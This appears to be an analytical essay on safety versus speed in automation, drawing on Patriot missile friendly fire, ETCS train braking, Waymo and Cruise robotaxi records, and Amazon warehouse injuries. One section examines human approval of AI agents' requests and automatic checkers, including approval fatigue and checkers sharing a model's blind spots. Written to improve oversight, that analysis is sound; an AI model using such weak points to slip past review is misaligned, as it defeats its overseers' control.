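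After this shooting, commanders added a human check. Batteries could stay in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so they couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley describes how this check failed when electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The officer either didn't know about the automatic setting or forgot it under pressure.

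The check gave commanders time for a second look, but its effect depended on a setting elsewhere in the system. Perrow had this kind of interaction in mind when he warned that safeguards can create new accidents. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have ended the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

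The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that few of the objects in the sky were enemy missiles. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. At one in 1,000, about four alarms in five would have been false. Trusting an alarm makes sense during the heavy missile attacks that the board says the largely automatic system was designed for, but much less sense when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

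Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends heavily on how it is measured. The system shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,000 sorties, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the 11 engagements by US units (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The board also judged all nine missile engagements to be successes or probable successes, so the system's speed had real value.

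Hawley traces the shootings to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but the operators' training didn't cover this. The Army drilled crews in routines and often gave key positions to inexperienced people. The general who asked for Hawley's study summed up the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge had described much the same problem 20 years before.

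### More control for operators, or better design?

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support them. Hawley agrees that soldiers should make the final decision to fire, but writes that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and quick for a person to take part in directly. The Army could let the computer handle ballistic missiles and leave decisions about aircraft to people. But this relies on the computer to tell missiles from aircraft, and the F/A-18 was shot down after being misclassified as a ballistic missile. The division makes sense only if operators have an independent way to check what the target is.

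ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on AI in warfare, emphasizes design. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a weapon is in use, and calls for certification before the military awards a contract. This would slow the rollout without necessarily slowing the weapon. Reviewers would have time to examine the design, while an operator may have only one minute to act.

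The Patriot record partly supports ARI. The broad criteria and the all-or-nothing automatic mode were design choices that a certifier could have questioned. But the missing radio equipment, the unloaded codes and the ambiguous order arose in the field, so certification before purchase would have to be combined with checks on how each unit uses the weapon. Those checks would have to be repeated when the weapon's mission changes, as Patriot's did from shooting down aircraft to shooting down ballistic missiles.

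### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI agents can put their users in a similar position. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, applies Bainbridge's paper to office work where agents do the tasks and a person monitors them. Unlike missile defense, much of this work can wait, so a user can slow the agent to a pace a person can follow. But that gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive. Software teams that review AI-written code face the same choice.

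Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. A user who reviews each request for 30 seconds spends 50 minutes a day to catch one harmful request every two working weeks. The effort might be worthwhile if the harmful request would delete a customer database, but it will feel pointless day to day.

Approval rates can't show whether users are paying attention. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly careful user approves 99.9% of requests, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. If experienced users approve more than beginners, they may have learned which requests are safe, set the agent better tasks, or stopped reading. To find out which, a developer needs to measure how often users refuse harmful requests.

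The developer could plant harmless test requests that look dangerous and count how many users refuse them. This might also keep users alert, but Bainbridge warns that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it. She also cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. An agent may save its user little time if every step needs careful checking. An approval prompt also doesn't help if the agent can act without asking, so the agent's permissions matter as much as the user's attention.

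### Sampling, automatic checks and undoing mistakes

Reviewing a sample is the simplest way to keep a fast machine under human supervision. If the machine takes 60 actions an hour, one person can examine a random 6 of them for five minutes each, or 240 in a 40-hour week. If the reviewer would recognise any fault and finds none, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.25% of all actions are faulty. But nine in ten harmful actions go ahead unreviewed, so sampling is good for finding common faults but poor at preventing a rare disaster.

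Automatic checks can examine every action without a queue. Their main weakness is that the checker may make the same errors as the system. Suppose the system gets 1% of actions wrong and the checker misses 5% of those errors. If the checker is equally likely to miss any type of error, one action in 2,000 is wrong but still approved. Now suppose a fifth of the errors come from a blind spot they share, so the checker misses all of those and 5% of the rest. It then misses 24% of errors, and about one action in 420 is wrong but approved. Even if the checker caught every error outside the blind spot, the rate would be one in 500.

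Two AI models that learned from similar data may well share blind spots. A cruder check of a different kind, such as a fixed spending limit, can therefore add more protection than a check by a similar model. Automatic checks also send false alarms to people. If the checker flags a tenth of 60 actions an hour, the reviewer is back to reviewing 6 an hour, which is manageable. If it flags a fifth, the reviewer is at full capacity and the queue grows without limit.

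Reversible actions can go ahead before anyone reviews them, as Wikipedia edits do, but somebody still has to notice a mistake while it can be undone. If an email program holds outgoing messages for 10 minutes, the user has only that long to catch an error. Patriot operators could abort a missile in flight, but nobody did so in time to save the F/A-18. Mistakes can also spread to later actions. If an agent taking 60 actions an hour corrupts a price list and nobody notices for two hours, the error may affect 120 more actions. Restoring the list doesn't undo the orders that customers placed at the wrong prices.

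An operator can combine these remedies by sorting actions by how easily they can be undone. If only 6 of the 60 hourly actions are hard to reverse, one reviewer can spend five minutes on each before it goes ahead, while automatic checks cover the rest and a second person samples them, so the machine keeps most of its speed. Sorting then becomes the critical step, because an irreversible action with the wrong label goes through the fast channel, as the F/A-18 did.

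## What have automatic trains and driverless cars shown?

Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response was adequate for failures that develop within seconds. Railways have built one in automatic train protection, which tracks a train's speed and position and applies the brakes while the train can still stop in time. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains how the European Train Control System (ETCS) does this. An onboard computer calculates the train's stopping distance several times a second. It shows the driver when to brake, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't.

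### Fixed and moving blocks

Conventional signals divide a line into blocks, and a train may enter a block only after the train ahead has left it. The equipment detects that a train is in a block but not where, so the signals have to hold the next train back as if the one ahead were at the near end. Risktec's *Sending the right signals* describes moving block, the alternative that engineers installed on London's Jubilee line. Each train reports its position and speed, and a control centre tells the train behind how far it can safely go.

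Suppose trains are 125 m long, travel at 20 m/s and need 250 m to stop. With fixed blocks 400 m long, a train may have to stay 650 m behind the one ahead, which puts the trains 39 seconds apart. With moving blocks and a 20 m allowance for position error, 270 m is enough, and the interval falls to 20 seconds. Both keep the full 250 m for braking. The extra 400 m was needed mostly because nobody knew exactly where the train ahead was, so locating it more precisely lets the line carry more trains.

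The old fixed blocks gave some accidental protection, because a train with weak brakes might still stop within the spare distance. With moving blocks, safety depends more on correctly estimating how well the train brakes.

In service, trains run much further apart than 20 seconds because they also have to stop at stations. The Jubilee line was due to go from 24 to 27 trains an hour at the busiest times from July 2011, according to Transport for London's *Final set of partial Jubilee line closures to pave way for completion*. It reached 30 in spring 2012, according to London SE1, a local news site. Transport for London's *Victoria line upgrade helps to deliver most frequent train service in UK* (2014) reports that two other lines also ran more trains after getting new signals.

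| Line | Peak trains per hour, before | Peak trains per hour, after | Average interval, before | Average interval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jubilee | 24 | 30 | 150 s | 120 s |
| Victoria | 28 | 34 | 129 s | 106 s |
| Northern (upgrade unfinished) | 20 | 22 | 180 s | 164 s |

The Victoria line also got new trains, so the signals don't account for all of its improvement. The Jubilee line is better evidence, because its longer trains and four additional trains arrived in 2006, years before the new signals. Neither Transport for London nor Risktec gives collision rates from before and after the upgrade. The upgrade therefore shows that a railway can run 25% more trains while keeping enough room to stop, but not that accidents fell.

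Moving blocks also help a line recover from delays. A London Underground director quoted by RailUK said that once a hold-up ends, controllers can send off the waiting trains at the shortest safe intervals. But the brakes come on automatically if a control centre, an onboard computer or the link between them fails, so an unreliable safety system would make the line slower.

The Jubilee line gained operating speed, but only after a late and disruptive rollout. The contractor, Tube Lines, had planned to finish by the end of 2009, but the whole line did not switch over until June 2011. Because the railway was still in use, engineers had to test the system at night and at weekends, and passengers faced repeated weekend closures. For several months, trains changed from one system to the other partway along the line, so engineers added alarms and braking protection at the boundary.

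### When braking curves are too cautious

Train protection can also take capacity away. An ETCS computer has to allow for brakes that work less well than they should, so it reduces the train's nominal emergency deceleration:

guaranteed deceleration = nominal deceleration × K_dry × (K_wet + w·(1 − K_wet)).

K_dry allows for variation between brakes on dry rails, and K_wet for the grip lost on wet ones. The company that runs the track chooses w, which is 0 if braking calculations must always assume wet rails and 1 if they can assume dry ones. It also chooses how confident to be about the brakes, which determines K_dry.

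In the European Railway Agency's example of a train at 300 km/h, K_dry is about 0.8, low enough that the brakes fall short of it only once in a billion emergency stops on dry rails. K_wet is 0.893 and w is 0, so the computer calculates the braking distance using about 71% of the nominal deceleration. On level track, this makes the distance 40% longer than it would be at the full nominal deceleration. With w set to 1, it would be 25% longer.

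The example also includes a downhill slope, speed measurement errors, the time the brakes take to build up force, and 13 seconds for the driver to respond. Altogether, the driver gets the first instruction to brake 7.5 km before the stopping point, a distance the train covers in 90 seconds. Trains will keep having to slow down if the gap between them is shorter than this distance plus the length of a block and the distance covered during signalling delays.

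Some of that distance can be unnecessary. In another of the agency's examples, a three-coach train is travelling at 160 km/h. If the computer stores detailed data about the train's brakes, the instruction comes 2,107 m before the stopping point. If it has only a standard percentage for braking power, the distance is 2,464 m. Using the standard percentage adds 357 m, or eight seconds, to the interval behind the train.

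The worst conflicts arise when a railway adds ETCS to a line whose signals were not designed for it. Feltz and Niessen (2017) studied this in Luxembourg, where trains receive instructions only as they pass transmitters fixed to the track. The first transmitter with information about the next signals stands about 300 m before the warning signal. Suppose that is 1,300 m before the main signal, and a train's computer calculates that it needs 1,500 m to stop. The driver then gets an instruction to brake when the train is still 200 m from the transmitter, even if the line ahead is clear.

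Feltz and Niessen resolved such conflicts by adjusting the correction factors, the braking performance required of trains, and some operating rules. The factors can't be changed so much that they create a danger. The European Railway Agency adds that nobody has quantified how reliable the braking curve is when a railway tunes the factors to fit its old signals. Retuning may remove excess caution or use up a safety margin unnoticed. The railway needs data on how its trains actually brake to find out which.

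None of this shows how many trains an hour a particular line lost. Marek, Myslivec and Drápal (2020), in *The ETCS braking curves model*, argue that the curves harm operations and "possibly" capacity, because the calculation takes too little account of whether a train is already braking. AŽD, a Czech signalling supplier, proposes a correction in *ETCS Braking curves* and expects it to improve capacity and probably safety, since drivers would need to override the system less often. As a supplier, AŽD has an interest in such a change, but the mechanism is plausible.

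ETCS doesn't always slow a line down, and the railways that gained capacity with it had redesigned the line around it. Railway Gazette's *Full service with Level 2* reports trains running at two-minute intervals and 160 km/h on a Swiss line. The line uses a version of ETCS that sends instructions by radio, so a train anywhere on the line can be told that the track ahead is clear. Reinhart and Scherrer (2022), in notes from a railway workshop, record that ETCS braking curves are much more restrictive than those of older national systems, and that copying the old signal layout into ETCS doesn't increase capacity. Behnsch (2019), in *ERTMS and ETCS Performance Optimisation*, records much shorter blocks on the Paris–Lyon line and credits automatic driving with sustained, repeatable performance.

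### Waymo's crash record

A railway can keep other traffic off its tracks, but a robotaxi shares the street with people no control centre directs, so judging its safety takes a long record of driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the longest. Waymo (2026) compares more than 220 million driverless miles in five areas, up to the end of March 2026, with human driving in the same places.

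Several earlier comparisons covered fewer miles but went through peer review or drew on different data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS), summarises a comparison by Kusano and colleagues covering 7.1 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. A third comparison, accepted by the journal Traffic Injury Prevention, covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, according to Waymo.

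| Driverless miles | What the comparison counts | Reduction relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to police | 55% |
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% |
| 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | 92% |
| 56.7 million | Crashes that injured pedestrians | 92% |
| 56.7 million | Crashes that injured cyclists | 82% |
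| 56.7 million | Injury crashes at intersections | 96% |
| 220 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% |
| 220 million | Crashes with serious or fatal injuries | 94% |

The claims study also compared Waymo with recent human-driven cars that had modern driver assistance. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than those cars, so its newer cars explain little of the difference.

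The 94% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo's dashboard reports it as 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 50 expected and 3 observed. If such crashes happen independently, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Even if the human benchmark were exactly right, the reduction could therefore be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. That is strong evidence of fewer serious crashes, but the data are too sparse to conclude much about deaths alone, which are rarer still.

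Waymo compares its cars with human driving on surface streets, so the results don't cover freeways. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, notes that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo also chooses what to publish, but it must report crashes to federal regulators, whose records outsiders can examine.

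*Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses those federal records to compare the mix of crashes across all driverless operators from 2021 to 2024. This method needs no mileage figures, but it can't measure crash rates. The reasoning is that if all crashes fall by 80% and those at intersections fall by 96%, the share of crashes at intersections falls to a fifth of what it was. The study finds that the mix agrees in direction with Waymo's published rates.

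A fleet's crash rate can fall while its total number of crashes rises. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, but the number of crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year because more of them were on the road. If the rate fell by a quarter, for example, the fleet must have driven four times as many miles.

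Whether the city became safer depends on what those trips replaced. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so each mile carries 18% of the human risk. Injury crashes fall overall if more than 18% of robotaxi miles, including those driven empty between passengers, replace human driving, and rise if fewer than 18% do.

### Do the cars get people there quickly?

A low crash rate doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are fast as well as safe, because a fleet that drove everywhere at 10 mph would probably also injure few people. The evidence on trip times is much thinner than that on crashes, and most of it comes from individual rides and complaints.

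When Waymo began offering freeway rides in Los Angeles, Fox 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* followed an early passenger, Harry Campbell. His car kept mostly to the right-hand lanes and never went over the 65 mph limit. Campbell gave the ride a B-plus and wished it had gone faster. Keeping to the limit makes the car slower than drivers who break it, but a regulator would hardly call that excessive caution.

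Stopping is a more serious problem. Baron recounts in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that robotaxis in San Francisco repeatedly held up traffic and blocked emergency vehicles. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions cars that shut down during a power outage. A car that stops when its software has low confidence can protect the people around it but delay an ambulance, and Waymo's crash rate wouldn't include the resulting harm.

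Even at low speed, a driverless car can have too little room to stop. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a child ran into the road from between queuing cars, and a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries, according to federal investigators' preliminary findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). With the half-second reaction time and ordinary braking used earlier for stopping distances, a car needs about 8.6 m to stop from 17 mph and about 3.9 m from 10 mph. Driving past every school queue at 10 mph would prevent some of these crashes but make trips slower.

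### Uber and the cost of false alarms

Uber's crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is the clearest case of a company giving up safety for a smoother ride. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian after engineers had suppressed the software's braking to avoid false alarms. False alarms are a real problem, because a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag is unpleasant to ride in, and drivers behind may run into it.

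However, waiting for more evidence uses up stopping distance. Suppose a car travelling at 18 m/s (40 mph) detects something 50 m ahead, takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s². It stops after 36 m. If the software waits one more second to confirm that the object is real, the car travels another 18 m before braking and hits it at about 7 m/s.

Better perception could have reduced both false alarms and missed pedestrians. With the perception system it had, Uber accepted more danger in exchange for fewer interruptions. The person behind the wheel was supposed to make up for the added danger, but people are bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene.

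### Cruise and the loss of permission

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, is a test case for the argument that a bad accident reduces operations more than caution does. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in a crash, and the company lost its permits. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025) cites a 2024 TechCrunch report that General Motors was giving up on Cruise robotaxis.

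The outcome was far worse than the three-month suspension in the earlier example of delivery robots. In that example, a fleet that worked 20% faster had a lower expected output than the slower fleet only if the chance of suspension was above two thirds. If an early accident closes the business permanently, the faster fleet's expected output is 1.2 × (1 − q) times the slower fleet's, where q is the chance of such an accident. The faster fleet's expected output is then lower once q is above one sixth. The risk of permanent closure gives a company a much stronger reason to be careful, if its managers take that risk seriously before an accident.

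The crash may not have been the only reason Cruise's business ended. But the argument for caution depends on regulators distinguishing between companies, and they did. Waymo kept expanding, and in November 2025 California let it operate across the whole Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

### Waymo and the school buses

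All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports that Waymo said the lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car's angle.

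Austin's school district had counted 20 violations by 1 December. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo updated its software by 17 November, and that the district asked it to suspend service while children were getting on and off buses until the problem was solved. Waymo refused, and the violations continued. In December, it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over the fault. For software, a recall means filing a formal notice and installing an update.

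Pausing service during school bus loading and unloading, as the district requested, would have somewhat reduced the cars' availability but not their speed on the road. If loading and unloading took four hours on each of 180 school days, the pause would have covered about 8% of the hours in a year in that one district. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, but Waymo could have made the comparison after a pause.

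It is still unclear whether more assertive driving played a part. NHTSA describes cars that slowed or stopped and then passed the bus. The software could have misread the signals, or it could have judged the road to be clear and moved off too readily. Waymo says its cars proceeded cautiously when nobody was present, which fits the second explanation but doesn't establish it.

One incident had a different cause, an error by a remote worker whose check was meant to help the car move on. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus, the first vehicle to do so, and its software sent a question to the worker, in Michigan, about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

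In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March. *Assured Autonomy*, by Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), cites the recall to argue that average performance is a weak guide when rare failures cause most of the harm. The known school-bus violations in Austin need not affect Waymo's injury rate, because a car can pass a bus illegally many times before a child steps in front of it.

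### Freeways and the pace of rollout

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its co-chief executive called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". A car has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy at 65 mph as at 25 mph, and rare events such as roadworks and police operations look different on freeways than on city streets. State senator Dave Cortese warned that the company was taking a tremendous risk by trying to grow as fast as it could.

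Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. In June, it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It resumed freeway service in July and expanded its California service area in August.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from driverless operation on the state's freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

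Nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident, and Waymo's injury record on surface streets was as good as before. The department banned Waymo from freeways because a failure had recurred despite earlier fixes. It acted on near misses instead of waiting for a death, and most of the service kept running because the ban didn't cover surface streets.

The ban limits Waymo's rollout by restricting where it can operate, but passengers will notice it as slower trips. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the ban could change routes, journey lengths and costs. A 13-mile trip takes 12 minutes at 65 mph and 31 minutes at an average of 25 mph. If Waymo had solved the construction-zone problem before expanding, it would have started freeway service later but might have kept it.

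Other companies are still speeding up deployment. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin, the Los Angeles Times reports. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, plans to have 30,000 of them on US highways by 2030, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

California's draft rules for autonomous heavy trucks would require at least a million test miles before commercial service, according to FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. A million miles without a serious crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 per million miles. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers on city streets have about 0.23 serious crashes per million miles. Showing with the same confidence that trucks do no worse would take about 13 million miles without a serious crash. Highway trucks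 need their own benchmark, but the difference between these two rates matters at Aurora's planned scale of 30,000 trucks. If each truck drove 100,000 miles a year, 0.23 serious crashes per million miles would mean about 700 a year, and 3 per million would mean 9,000.

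## Are safer automated workplaces less productive?

People in an automated warehouse still do part of the work. Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, they have to keep up with the machines, which bring them the next task as soon as they finish the last one. Automation can protect these workers from some injuries while exposing them to others through the faster pace.

### Robots and injuries in Amazon's warehouses

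In Amazon's older warehouses, workers walk long distances to collect ("pick") customers' orders. In the robotic ones, low robots carry tall containers of stock to workers at fixed stations. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) found 40% fewer severe injuries with robots but 77% more non-severe ones. The study covered more than 140 US warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

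George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) distinguishes severe injuries, such as broken bones, which make people miss work, from non-severe ones, such as sprains or repetitive strain, which often lead to lighter duties but no missed days. How an injury is classified depends partly on managers, who can keep an injured person on shift instead of sending them home if the warehouse has plenty of light work.

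Ravindran and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to the pace of work. They say robots take over heavy lifting and long walks, while the remaining work becomes faster and more repetitive. In online posts, workers at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting, but some reported targets two to three times as high as at older sites. Non-severe injuries also rose most sharply in busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. This supports the researchers' explanation, since the workload changes during the year while the robots stay the same, although temporary staff hired for the holidays may also get hurt more easily.

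With the study's percentages, total injuries rise if more than about a third were non-severe to begin with. A warehouse with 6 severe and 3 non-severe injuries a year per 100 workers would end up with 3.6 and 5.3, so the total would hardly change. A warehouse that started with 4 of each would end up with 2.4 and 7.1, an increase of 19% in the total.

Injury rates look better per item picked than per worker. If the robots let each person pick twice as many items, severe injuries per item fall by 70% and non-severe ones by about 12%, even though workers suffer more strains per shift.

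Other comparisons of Amazon's robotic and non-robotic sites give conflicting results on serious injuries. Engadget reports an analysis by Reveal, an investigative news outlet. OnLabor gives figures from the Strategic Organizing Center (SOC), a coalition of labour unions, and a newer SOC study appears in the Royal Examiner. Amazon has also published its own comparison.

| Analysis | Period | Type of injury | Rate at robotic sites compared with others |
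|---|---|---|---|
| Ravindran and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Severe | 40% lower |
| Ravindran and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Non-severe | 77% higher |
| Reveal | 2016–2019 | Serious | 50% higher |
| SOC | 2019 | Serious | More than 54% higher |
| Amazon | 2022 | All recordable, and those causing lost time | Lower |
| SOC | Published 2026 | Serious | 28% higher (7.3 against 5.7 per 100 workers) |

Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. If "serious" includes injuries that put people on light duties, a rise in strains could outweigh a fall in broken bones. But on the figures from Ravindran and colleagues, the combined count would rise by 50% only if about three quarters of those injuries had been non-severe before the robots arrived. Differences between the sites probably matter too. Robotic warehouses may be larger or busier, and in a simple comparison the effects of size and workload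 are counted as effects of the robots. Ravindran and colleagues used a triple-difference method, which can remove the effects of many lasting differences between sites, but not those of other changes made at the same time as the robots were introduced.

### What Amazon's own analysts found

Amazon itself had been studying the link between speed and injuries. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee, describes several of these studies. The staff also interviewed workers, some of whom said they skipped ladders or lifted heavy items alone to meet their targets. Workers who volunteered to speak aren't a random sample of Amazon's workforce, so the company's own documents are stronger evidence.

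Amazon started Project Soteria in 2020 to find out why its injury rate had fallen 40% below the 2019 level early in the pandemic. Analysts studied about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 possible factors. They concluded that Amazon had reduced injuries by temporarily suspending automatic discipline for its slowest workers and by offering unlimited unpaid time off. They estimated that every 15 hours of flexible time off cut a full-time worker's chance of reporting an injury by 15%.

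The analysts wanted to keep the changes. Senior managers refused and asked for proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or delaying deliveries. The analysts then calculated how much faster people could work without more injuries. For one picking job, they proposed raising the rate from 282 items an hour to 341, but only with full staffing, many more written warnings and over 600% more unpaid time off. This would have been deliberate risk compensation, because the extra staff and rest would have allowed a faster pace instead of reducing injuries. The committee saw no evidence that Amazon adopted the proposal.

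In 2022, after Soteria's analysts proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new container reached a worker, Amazon asked a second team, Core AI, to check their work. Contrary to Soteria, Core AI reported that faster workers had lower injury rates. People who averaged 250 items an hour had little more than half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that some workers were both slower and more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". It recommended against testing the pause, and Amazon did not test it.

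Core AI's finding is compatible with speed causing injuries. Suppose experienced workers pick 250 items an hour and have 4 injuries a year per 100 people, while beginners pick 100 and have 8. If the company makes everyone work 10% faster and this raises both injury rates by 10%, the rates become 4.4 and 8.8. The experienced workers are still hurt half as often as the beginners, even though the extra speed has harmed both groups.

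Core AI also couldn't follow individual workers over time, and it acknowledged that some may have slowed down because they were already hurt. The same problem weakens one of Soteria's findings. In some warehouses, a worker's injury risk doubled after a first warning for slowness. Soteria's analysts blamed stress and fear of dismissal, but a sore back could have caused both the slow work and the later injury report. The pandemic also changed many things at once, so the 40% fall is weak evidence for any single policy. An experiment that paused the containers at randomly chosen warehouses would have been much more informative than either analysis.

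### A pilot that gained both, and a limit that didn't

Amazon tested job rotation at one warehouse in Washington state from April to June 2021. Pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different task. Injuries to muscles, joints and tendons fell by half. The average picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the pilot it was higher than at the start.

If that result held elsewhere, rotation would be a clear case of slack. A manager who stopped the trial after a few weeks would have concluded that safety reduces speed. But the trial covered one site for about three months, and the rate may have recovered for other reasons, such as practice or a change in orders. Amazon has said that it uses some form of job rotation, but the committee found no evidence that it extended this programme.

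Another internal study, Project Elderwand, found a harder choice between safety and output. It recommended that pickers handle no more than 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, to protect their lower backs. The average was 2,398, so the limit would have reduced an average picker's output by 19%.

The analysts estimated that the limit would also cut the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%. This matches the cut in output exactly, which suggests that they assumed risk was proportional to the number of items. If so, the limit wouldn't reduce injuries per item. Amazon would need 24% more shifts to fill the same orders, and the total number of injuries would stay the same, spread across a larger workforce.

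Elderwand's other estimate is less favourable to the limit. Injury risk rose by only 0.7% to 0.9% for every extra 100 items in a shift. At that rate, the limit would lower the risk per shift by 3% to 4%, but with 24% more shifts, total injuries would rise by almost a fifth. The estimated increase in risk may be too low, because people who can sustain a fast pace tend to be fitter. Damage may also build up over months, which would not show up in a comparison of shifts. A limit is most useful if danger rises steeply above some number of items, and Elderwand's analysts based theirs on a proposed threshold for strain on the lower back.

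Amazon didn't adopt the limit. It told the committee that it had tried software to enforce the limit with compulsory breaks, but that this didn't work. The committee points out that the company could have lowered its expected rates instead. Amazon kept an hourly 30-second prompt to stretch or breathe, which had shown no reduction in these injuries, according to an internal document. It also tested more frequent safety meetings for new workers and concluded that they reduced injuries.

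### Amazon's reply and the penalties it faces

Amazon called the Senate report's main premise "fundamentally flawed". It argued that if the premise were right, injuries would have risen as the company became faster and more productive, and said they hadn't.

Amazon's injury rate fell as the pace of work rose, so the company had room to improve both safety and speed. But the faster pace could still have caused injuries if better equipment and training prevented even more.

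Comparisons with other companies look worse for Amazon. The committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that its workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those at other companies' warehouses in each of the previous seven years. The gap with the industry average is smaller because that average includes Amazon. The committee also alleges that Amazon's first-aid staff delayed referrals to outside doctors, keeping some injuries out of the official count. If so, the true injury rates would be higher, but the delays would distort the comparison between robotic and traditional sites only if they were more common at one type of site.

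Fines give Amazon little reason to slow down. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, can fine an employer just over $16,000 for a serious violation. It proposed less than $300,000 in fines for more than 50 violations at Amazon over two years. In December 2024, Amazon settled with the agency for $145,000 and made commitments on ergonomics, according to Humanoid Liability's *Warehouse Robot Injuries*. In 2023 Amazon made that much profit about every two minutes, so the commitments matter far more than the money. The newest figures from the SOC, a labour coalition with its own interest in the result, suggest that the gap between robotic and other sites hasn't closed.

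### Random inspections in California

Researchers need to look beyond one company to find out whether safety generally reduces output. But firms that choose to invest in safety may also be better managed, which makes it hard to tell what the investment itself achieved. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided much of this problem because California's safety regulator had picked some workplaces for inspection at random. The study compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but hadn't been chosen.

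Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. He and his colleagues found no loss of sales, jobs or creditworthiness, and no greater risk of going out of business.

This is the best evidence here that enforcing safety rules can reduce injuries without much harm to a business. But it doesn't rule out a small loss. If sales growth varied across firms with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, then with 409 firms in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference in average growth would be about 7 points. An inspection that reduced sales by 3% could easily go unnoticed.

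The study also measures what happens after an inspector visits an ordinary workplace. Inspectors mostly look for breaches of existing rules, such as a missing guard on a saw, and adding a guard may hardly slow the work. A rule that limited the pace of work could affect sales very differently.

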